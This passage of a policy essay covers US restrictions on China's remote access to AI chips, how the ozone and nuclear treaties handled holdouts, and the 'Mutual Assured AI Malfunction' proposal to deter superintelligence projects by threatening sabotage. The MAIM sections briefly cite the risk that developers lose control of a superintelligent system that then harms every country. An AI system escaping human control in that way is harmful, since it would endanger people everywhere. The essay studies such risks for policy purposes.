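Chinese developers can also rent computing power from foreign data centres. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, by Singh, cites figures from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggesting that such access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Until November 2026, American controls mostly covered where chips went and who received them, and largely did not restrict these rentals.

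The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, introduced two licence requirements. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. They also need a licence to supply chips to any data centre, wherever it is located, that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power.

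The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips in one data centre or several linked ones. DeepSeek said the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. That would take about five months on 750 chips of the same speed. A company could still train a model of that size without reaching the threshold, but its latest models may need far more computing power.

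The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see. Officials may struggle to tell whether a data centre uses its chips only for that. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that many Chinese companies were trying to secure foreign capacity before the rule arrived, which is one drawback of announcing or leaking a restriction before it takes effect.

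The rule contains a clearer threat against other governments than the chip controls contain against DeepSeek. The Bureau said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict imports from them, require more licences or treat them less favourably under the export rules. ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* adds that licence decisions will take into account how well a country controls its own exports and how far it cooperates with the Bureau. A government that cooperates can therefore expect some benefit, but the Bureau has not promised to lift the licence requirement in return.

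Malaysia had begun to tighten oversight before the Bureau made this threat. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia wants its data centres to keep getting American chips and has much less reason than China to defend Chinese developers. American pressure on such a country may therefore make enforcement abroad easier, even though Early found that countries that profit from trade with the target, as Malaysia does, had often undermined sanctions.

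### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, was an early test of whether Washington would enforce its rules in these countries. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8bn of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. In 2024 American officials began investigating whether some of the chips had reached China illegally. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the following month. The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 2026. By then, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had drawn attention to the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department, and a senator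 proposed giving the department 30 days to decide. Trump defended his commerce secretary as careful not to upset China.

The delay may not have let Megaspeed buy many more chips directly from Nvidia, which had already stopped selling to it. But it suggested to other intermediaries that an investigation could last years without a public penalty. Megaspeed's eventual listing weakened that impression, but it took unusual political pressure and is a poor guide to how quickly the Bureau would act in an ordinary case.

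The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains that the rule cites a significant risk of diversion but no actual instance of it. This lower standard lets the Bureau act without waiting for a criminal case. It may also worry law-abiding companies, which could be listed on suspicion. According to Fakti.bg, Alibaba called the listing of its Singapore unit a mistake and denied that the unit had ever diverted restricted chips.

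Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. When the Bureau lists a company over advanced chips, it usually adds Footnote 4, which applies a special version of the foreign direct product rule. Megaspeed's entry did not have the footnote. McGuire argued that without it, the listing might not cover most Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

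The Bureau rejected this. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate product rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide. The new rule for five countries required a licence for these chips, and the listing made the Bureau likely to refuse it. This answers McGuire's objection for the most powerful chips, but without Footnote 4, Megaspeed may still be able to buy some slower chips and networking equipment made outside the United States.

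Malaysia's trade ministry may have made the listing more effective than the American rule alone. It said it would advise the country's data-centre operators not to give the seven companies space or services, according to Tom's Hardware. That could affect the chips Megaspeed already has, which a ban on new purchases would not take away.

### What American companies lose

Nvidia has more to lose from chip controls than any other company. In its financial year to January 2025 it earned about $17bn in China, including Hong Kong, or 13% of its revenue. When Washington required licences to export the H20 chip there, Nvidia took a $4.5bn charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. It estimated that it also lost $2.5bn in sales that quarter and would lose about $8bn in the next.

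Nvidia's total revenue still rose by about 65% over the following year, because companies elsewhere wanted more AI chips than it could supply. The H20 had few other buyers, but TSMC could use the same factories to make chips for other markets. The controls therefore cost the American economy less than Nvidia lost in Chinese sales. If demand for AI chips fell, Nvidia would find it harder to replace its Chinese customers and would have more reason to oppose enforcement.

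Nvidia spends little on lobbying compared with the sales at stake. It disclosed less than $1m in federal lobbying costs in 2024 and a few million dollars in 2025. If lobbying raised the chance of keeping $17bn in annual sales by one percentage point, it would be worth $170m in expected revenue each year. The company publicly opposed the Biden administration's rule on worldwide chip exports, and the Bureau later repeated industry's complaint that the rule would stifle innovation, according to Kharon. Nvidia also lobbied against the November rule, The Tech Portal reports, but failed to stop it.

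Other American companies gain from the controls. Eastland and Diaz report that OpenAI and other leading developers support bills in Congress to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Fewer chips for Chinese rivals would help American developers compete. American cloud companies benefit from their exemption in the November rule, because competitors in Southeast Asia now need licences for chips that American companies can import more easily.

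Bills in Congress could make the export controls harder for a president to trade away. The AI Overwatch Act, for example, would let Congress review and block some chip sales, while the Chip Security Act would require ways to verify where chips are. According to Eastland and Diaz, both were on course in late November to become part of the annual defence bill. The bills would not by themselves make the administration more likely to list DeepSeek, because it would still decide which companies to list.

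Equipment makers can lose sales even when a rule does not mention chips. Applied Materials, an American company, estimated in October 2025 that the Affiliates Rule would cut its revenue by $600m over the next financial year, about 2% of its annual sales. It stood to recover much of this when the rule was suspended. Japanese and Dutch equipment makers may also lose Chinese customers when their governments match American controls, which gives those governments a reason to ask Washington for exemptions.

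China's retaliation hurts manufacturers that need rare earths. Ford stopped production at its Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it lacked rare-earth magnets. The United States imported only about $170m of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, a tiny sum compared with the value of its car industry, so China can do a great deal of damage while giving up little export income. Its threat to withhold rare earths again is therefore credible, at least until manufacturers find other suppliers.

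### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

The professor quoted by Global Times argues that American restrictions have done little to slow Chinese technology and have pushed companies to develop their own. The second claim is plausible, because Chinese developers who cannot count on Nvidia have more reason to buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which can spend the income on better products. But China was subsidising its chip industry long before October 2022, so the controls did not cause all of its recent progress.

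Demand for AI chips has grown faster than Chinese factories can increase supply. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's production would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output was growing faster. Both men favour controls and their figures are estimates, but restrictions on chipmaking equipment and fast memory plausibly explain why Huawei cannot make more chips.

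Researchers estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC made around two million parts for Huawei's AI processors before it stopped in 2024, apparently without knowing who the real customer was. Counting all of Huawei's products as evidence of Chinese substitution would therefore overstate what Chinese factories can make. The United States has also tried to discourage foreign companies from using Huawei's chips. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that using certain Huawei AI chips could violate American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*.

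Chinese developers have done better than Chinese chipmakers. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, matched one of OpenAI's leading models on several tests of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated a year later that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, which suggests that the controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind.

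Good Chinese models do not show that developers can manage without American chips. DeepSeek trained V3, on which it based R1, with H800 chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China before October 2023. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claimed in a social-media post in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for their latest models. The United States bars exports of those chips to China. The claim needs confirmation, but if it is right, chips smuggled into China or used in foreign data centres may explain part of the models' quality.

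When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading American models because it had been trained with less computation. The *Financial Times* had reported in August that the company failed to train an earlier model on Huawei chips and returned to Nvidia's. Other developers have trained smaller models on Huawei hardware, so this may become easier as the chips and software improve.

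The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the Chinese argument. Controls have encouraged Chinese companies to invest in substitutes but have also made those substitutes harder to produce. If China eventually makes enough good chips, a threat to withhold Nvidia's will be much weaker. Selling China more H200s might delay that, as Nvidia argues, but it would also help Chinese developers train better models in the meantime. Such sales could create only limited dependence, because Beijing is reluctant to let companies buy the chips.

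## How the ozone and nuclear treaties dealt with countries that resisted

A government acting alone can change its mind about a penalty, as the United States did over DeepSeek, whereas a treaty can fix the penalty in advance and commit many governments to it. Writers on AI agreements often look to two earlier treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids other members from acquiring them. The NPT has a mixed record with countries that resisted. Libya gave up its programme, Iran limited its own for a few years, and North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb.

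### The ban on trade with outsiders

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, break down the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. A country that stops using them pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Its effort may even be wasted if production moves to factories elsewhere, which economists call leakage.

The ozone treaty's negotiators dealt with resistance by restricting trade with non-parties, the states that had not joined. The 1987 version of *Article 4*, the treaty's clause on such trade, required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. Only developing-country members had to stop exporting to non-parties, starting in 1993. The amended text that UNEP publishes extends the export ban to all members. It also treats a state as a non-party for any chemical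 whose limits it has not accepted, so a country cannot accept only the old limits and still trade freely in chemicals added later. Members may exempt a non-party that meets the limits and supplies data to prove it, so a government could avoid the trade restrictions without joining the treaty.

The economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that leakage, the shift of production to non-members, made the ozone treaty's ban on trade with them credible. Members that had cut their own production stood to gain by cutting off an outsider that was expanding, so they would have had a practical reason to act even after it refused. According to Barrett, they never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. By contrast, a regulator often has little to gain from punishing an AI developer that has already finished its model.

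Barrett's earlier article, *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), described how trade penalties turn joining a treaty into a coordination problem, in which each government wants to do what most others are doing. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), lecture slides from Ruhr-Universität Bochum on his later work, gives a simple model of this.

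In a hypothetical group of eleven countries, phasing out the chemicals costs each country $100m, and each phase-out is worth $20m to every country, including the one that carries it out. If all eleven act, each spends $100m and receives $220m in benefits. But only $20m of that comes from a country's own phase-out, and it receives the benefits of the others' phase-outs whether or not it acts. Without a trade ban, each country is therefore $80m better off staying out, however many others have joined.

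Now suppose members refuse to trade in these chemicals with outsiders, and that trade between any two countries is worth $25m to each. A member loses its trade with every outsider, and an outsider loses its trade with every member. If n of the other ten countries have joined, the eleventh does better to join when

80 + 25 × (10 − n) < 25 × n

| Other countries that have joined (n) | Net cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
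|---|---|---|
| 0 | $330m | $0 |
| 5 | $205m | $125m |
| 6 | $180m | $150m |
| 7 | $155m | $175m |
| 10 | $80m | $250m |

A country does better by joining once seven others have joined. With fewer members, the trade ban discourages countries from joining, because members give up most of their trade. The Montreal negotiators reduced this danger by having the treaty take effect only when countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

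The example assumes that members will carry out the ban. Suppose ten countries have joined and the eleventh expands its production enough to cancel out two of their phase-outs. That costs each member $40m, while banning trade with the outsider costs each member $25m, so they are better off enforcing the ban. If the outsider could cancel out only one phase-out, enforcement would cost members more than it saved, and the outsider would have reason to doubt the threat.

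The negotiators later disagreed about the ban's main purpose, according to Brack, who studied the treaty's trade provisions. Some cared more about stopping leakage and others about getting countries to join. In Barrett's account, the two aims support each other because the wish to stop leakage made outsiders believe the threat.

### Paying the countries that held out

India at first resisted the ozone treaty because it planned to expand its production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries the extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got more time to reach the same limits. Barrett's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) reports that rich countries had put more than $2.5bn into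 the fund.

Barrett explains that the payments kept poorer countries from losing by joining, while the trade ban made them lose by staying out. In the example, a country does better to join once five others have, instead of seven, if a fund pays its whole $100m. The payments also made the threat easier to defend. Trade penalties against a poor country that had done little to cause the problem would have looked unfair, and Barrett warns that countries may retaliate against penalties they consider illegitimate. But somebody then had to make sure the rich countries paid.

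In the 1990s Russia, a member of the ozone treaty, said it would miss the deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting substances. Barrett says the other members implicitly threatened to restrict Russia's trade, and that this worked. But foreign donors also paid to close Russian factories, so the threat doesn't fully explain the outcome.

DuPont, an American company that was the largest producer of CFCs, with about a quarter of world output, had spent years disputing the need for new rules. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but lost interest because customers would not pay more for them. In 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. These chemicals made up only about 2% of its sales, and a limit would create customers for the substitutes. An international limit would also bind its foreign competitors, which an American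 law would not, so DuPont had a reason to support enforcement that it might otherwise have lobbied against.

### Why ozone was an easier problem

Barrett concedes that conditions were unusually favourable. Substitutes cost little compared with the skin cancer they would prevent, and the companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to make the substitutes. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs, and that some influential states had reason to act even if no others did. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, likewise argues that the United States accepted the ozone treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change because of the costs and benefits it expected from each. If he is right, the trade ban may have mattered less for the United States than for countries that joined later.

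CFCs also suited a trade ban because customs officers could stop a shipment of the chemical or a refrigerator that contained it. The members considered also banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as some electronics. Experts thought this impractical. A similar ban for climate change would have to cover almost everything, since making nearly any product releases greenhouse gases.

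The Kyoto Protocol lacked a credible penalty. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it also had to agree to its next limit, so it could insist on a generous one and cancel out the penalty. Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, which lets the injured country impose the penalty. In 2003 the United States kept illegal tariffs on imported steel until the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush removed the steel tariffs before the European ones began. Europe can therefore make credible threats against Washington, at least when it is defending its own trade and has a ruling in its favour.

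### How a nuclear finding reaches the Security Council

The NPT has no trade ban like Montreal's, and countries that stayed out have often suffered little for it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their tests in 1998 but had lifted most of them by the end of 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell India civilian technology.

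The nuclear treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors check declared nuclear material, take samples and report discrepancies to the agency's head, who informs the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can find by majority vote that a country has broken its inspection agreement, and then reports the breach to the United Nations Security Council. No country has a veto on the Board, but the Board cannot impose economic sanctions.

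The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member if at least nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against. So the Council may not act on a technical finding that reaches it. After North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, the IAEA Board reported it to the Council, but China opposed even a critical statement and the Council did nothing. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions over North Korean missile tests. Two years later a Russian veto ended the panel of experts that monitored the existing sanctions.

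The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran prevented permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. If a participant complained that Iran had seriously broken the agreement, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. To stop them, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from another permanent member. This "snapback" could restore the sanctions, but it could not make Russia or China enforce them at home.

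### North Korea, Libya and Iran

Inspectors detected North Korea's cheating early, in 1992, when their samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, but the deal collapsed after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006 and had conducted five more tests by late 2017, while the Security Council banned most of its exports. Better detection would have changed little by then. The government valued the weapons more than the trade it lost, and China, its main trading partner, did not want to put so much pressure on it that it collapsed. Attacking North Korea would also have risked an artillery bombardment of Seoul, which is about 50km from the border.

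Libya had much less to give up. It had bought parts for uranium centrifuges from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, but most were still in boxes. In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying more, and in December Libya announced that it would surrender the programme. Some American officials credited the invasion of Iraq that spring. The political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock gave more weight to years of sanctions and secret talks, in which Washington and London offered to restore relations and leave Muammar Gaddafi in power. Both explanations are plausible, because the talks on weapons began around the time of the invasion but Libya had been trying to get sanctions lifted since the 1990s.

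NATO countries bombed Gaddafi's forces during the 2011 uprising, and rebels killed him that October. The intervention had nothing to do with his old nuclear programme, and an unfinished programme would probably not have saved him. But North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament deal a trick to disarm a country before invading it. A government deciding whether to disarm will consider what happened to the last one that did, even if that government was attacked for an unrelated reason.

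The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and UN sanctions followed. Sanctions hurt Iran much more after 2012, when the European Union stopped buying its oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with its central bank. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. Europe's refineries had to find other suppliers, but rising American oil production helped keep the cost tolerable. In 2015 Iran agreed to cut its stock of enriched uranium to 300kg, limit enrichment to 3.67% and admit more inspectors. It later faced sanctions again even though it was complying.

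The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump still withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. European governments opposed the decision, but most large European companies left Iran to keep their American business. The chance of being punished despite complying (a in the earlier formula) had risen sharply. Iran waited a year, then began exceeding the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched a little further.

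On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold another round of talks, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the inspectors, which made it harder to detect what it did next. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions in August, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. At the end of 2025 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment sites and could not verify where Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was.

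These cases suggest that a threat meant to make a country give up a programme it values needs assurances at least as much as force. Libya's agreement, which covered a programme of little value, held for seven years. Iran's held for three, and the United States was the first to break it. A government that looks at both cases may conclude that a finished bomb protects it better than an agreement, and North Korea's survival seems to support that view.

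### The 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor

Scholars still disagree about whether Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor slowed Iraq's nuclear programme or spurred it. Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor in June 1981, before it started operating. Defenders of the strike say it denied Saddam Hussein plutonium at a dangerous time. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War of 1991, thanked the Israeli air force commander for making that war easier.

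The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which drew on Iraqi sources and interviews with scientists. She found that the earlier programme had drifted, with no firm decision to build a bomb. After the strike, Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work secretly enriching uranium. The effort grew to involve thousands of people. The reactor itself was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French engineers and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it.

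Her evidence that the secret effort expanded after the attack is strong, but Saddam was at war with Iran and might have expanded it anyway. The strike probably closed one route to a bomb and hastened his search for another that was harder to detect. Inspectors uncovered and dismantled that second programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Anyone threatening to sabotage an AI project would also have to consider whether the developer would resume work in secret.

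### Applying the precedents to AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. Only countries with a certified system for regulating the most powerful AI models could import advanced chips. This would work more like Montreal's trade ban than the NPT, because countries that stayed out would be penalised automatically. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Fewer governments would therefore have to cooperate.

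Barrett's reasoning about leakage also applies to chip sales. If members limited dangerous training at home but sold chips to outsiders, developers could train the same systems abroad, so members worried about those systems would gain by refusing to sell. A ban on sales would put less pressure on a country to join if it could make its own chips. In the example, if trade between two countries were worth only $5m instead of $25m, the last country would stay out even after all the others had joined. China may approach that position if its chipmakers improve.

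A ban could cover chips and perhaps access to models. It could hardly cover goods designed with the help of a forbidden model, for the same reason that members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning goods made with CFCs.

DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, but AI developers have no clear equivalent. A company that stops building more powerful models can go on selling its existing ones, but has no obvious replacement for the profits it expected from the next generation. A fund could help poorer countries, and Belfield's proposed agency would share the benefits of AI with members, but paying the leading American and Chinese developers to stop would cost far more than the $2.5bn that Barrett reports for ozone. Barrett also warns that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve the most, because countries are then more tempted to stay out, and deterring them takes penalties so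 severe that members hesitate to impose them.

Detection may also be harder for AI. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, and in 2018 they reported a rise in emissions of one banned type, much of which they later traced to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers and the emissions fell. A training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. Belfield would rely on reports of chip use and visits to data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also cites the nuclear treaty as a model, and proposes tracking chips from the factory and building limits on training into the hardware. Such limits would work even against a developer that did not believe any threat, but the authors acknowledge that some of the technology is not ready. They add that any limit on computing power would have to change as developers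 learned to train capable models with less of it, which makes a lasting rule harder to write than one about kilograms of uranium.

The Security Council would be of little use against the leading developers, because most are in the United States or China, which both have vetoes. A snapback could prevent a veto from protecting a developer in a smaller country, but only if the permanent members agreed to it beforehand. They agreed to one for Iran, but none of them has accepted such a rule for itself.

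## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage

A government that fears an American or Chinese AI project cannot expect the Security Council to stop it, but might be able to sabotage it. In March 2025, three Americans proposed a system of deterrence based on this possibility: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would let a rival alone build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, and that each would disable the other's project if necessary. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

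The United States and China could each threaten sabotage while facing the same threat from the other. The threat is aimed at the host state more than at the developer, since the host state either runs the project or chooses to let it continue.

### Why a state would attack a rival's project

According to the paper, a rival's superintelligence project is dangerous whether or not its developers keep control of the system. If they do, one state might have AI scientists that design weapons faster than anyone else can counter them, and might even be able to disable another country's nuclear forces. If they lose control, the system could harm every country, including those that had no part in building it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not remove the first danger. Russia,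 for example, would hardly trust such a promise from the United States.

How much one state has to fear depends on how far ahead its rival gets. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that China would probably not lose its place as a great power if its AI always remained nearly as good as America's. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country will pull far ahead, partly because a rival could steal the leader's models. They also think that countries could protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep deterring attacks.

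Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a large gap because of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps and to reach some fields much sooner than others, so that no single moment makes one state dominant. A government would have to choose between these forecasts before it could know which was right. If it agreed with Mazarr, it would have little reason to attack.

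The next premise is that states can sabotage such projects. The data centres needed to train the most powerful models are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and they all depend on a fragile supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on its models.

If both premises hold, a state that expects sabotage has reason not to start building superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney describe how this could lead to peace. In their scenario, China would rather risk war than be dominated, and the United States would rather slow its AI development than fight China, so both agree to slow down. The two critics found it unclear whether the paper was predicting this outcome or recommending it. In a comment under their article, a defender of the paper replied that it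 does some of each, explaining that AI projects are already vulnerable and that states should try to keep them that way.

### Escalation and the measures to control it

The paper describes a ladder of increasingly serious measures. A state would begin with covert interference that spoils a rival's training runs. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. At each step, the rival has a chance to back down, and the state shows that it is serious and finds out whether a milder measure was enough.

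Hendrycks and his co-authors think states would drift into a dangerous version of this standoff if nobody planned it. They recommend several measures to make it more stable:

- States should tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, and keep discussing these limits as the technology changes.
- They should learn to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot.
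- Companies should build large data centres far from cities.
- States should not fortify their projects so heavily that rivals suspect a bid for dominance.
- Inspections, partly carried out by AI, should gradually reduce the need for spies.

The fourth measure conflicts with the paper's goal of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because a developer that protects its models from thieves also makes them harder for a foreign government to tamper with.

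### Preventing success instead of punishing it

In the Cold War, each superpower threatened to retaliate if attacked, which it could do because some of its weapons would survive. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, describes this as the difference between punishment and denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens to make a rival worse off even if it gets what it wants, while deterrence by denial persuades the rival that it won't get it. The first steps on MAIM's ladder are denial and the last are punishment.

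MAIM resembles MAD in that both keep each side vulnerable so that neither tries to dominate. But Mazarr points out that the superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be constantly ready to strike first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal version of the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

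(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If I is 1, D is 100 and π is one half, the prize must be worth at least 102. If D rises to 1,000, the prize must be worth at least 1,002, so more destructive retaliation makes an attack less attractive. By contrast, in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, the model assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and that both sides suffer fully if the winner loses control of its system. A state therefore cannot escape the disaster by letting its rival go first, and a worse disaster gives it no additional reason to wait. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the prospect of sabotage will restrain states where fear of the disaster does not.

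Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is an unmistakable act, the victim sees it coming and knows who did it, the victim's own weapons survive and get through, nuclear weapons do not escape their owners' control, and both sides know all this. They argue that AI clearly fails four of these conditions and may fail the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of the conditions matter only for retaliation, and that training runs that keep failing are a bad investment no matter who is causing the failures.

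This is a fair answer if the only aim is to stop the project. But a ladder of escalation is also meant to warn the target, and an anonymous attack does that poorly. A developer whose training run failed for unknown reasons might blame its own software and try again.

### What a rival can see

A state has to recognise a dangerous project before it can attack it. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that this is possible in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits. He gives four reasons:

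- Chips and data centres are easy to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.
- A breakthrough could happen faster than spies can report it.
- At least a dozen American companies work on leading models, many of them at several sites.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, because whoever learns how far a rival has got may also be stealing its methods.

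Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If China bought chips for an ordinary cloud service and Washington mistook this for a superintelligence project, it might start a needless conflict. If Washington missed a new method, it might act too late or not at all. Arnold worries that each side would strike early because it expected the other to.

MIRI objects that states could not agree on where the limit lies. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it where thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is much too late, because such systems might give their owner a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. A state could also approach the limit gradually. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, so even the developer may not know how close it is to the limit. The developer can also keep improving a model after training.

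Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that a vague limit can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no country has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Talks could make the limits clearer, and if talks failed, mild sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

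The power grid is a weak example because foreign governments may have had other reasons not to attack it. A grid failure would also be obvious to everyone, whereas two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a laboratory had automated its research. A vague limit may keep a cautious state well away from danger, but it gives the state making the threat no clear point at which to act and lets a bold state keep testing the limit. This objection would be much weaker if both sides allowed inspections.

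*Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but it would be relying on the threat to get the inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening to attack if its rival refused inspectors, since a refusal is easy to see. But it might then attack a harmless project, which a leader would find harder to justify.

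*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about imperfect detection. It models two countries that have agreed to hold back, though either could secretly cheat. In its main example, where complying has a payoff of 2.5 for a country, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. Discovering the cheating would take 31 months on average, which, combined with the 32% chance, implies that the other side has about a year to respond.

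In the model, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut this to 10%, the other side would have to discover cheating within about five months on average. Both countries could also race because each expects the other to, or one could stay out of the agreement because it finds the monitoring too burdensome.

How much detection is enough depends on the prize. Let C be the value of complying, T the value of cheating undetected, and R the value of being caught. Cheating does not pay if the chance of detection is at least

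(T − C) / (T − R)

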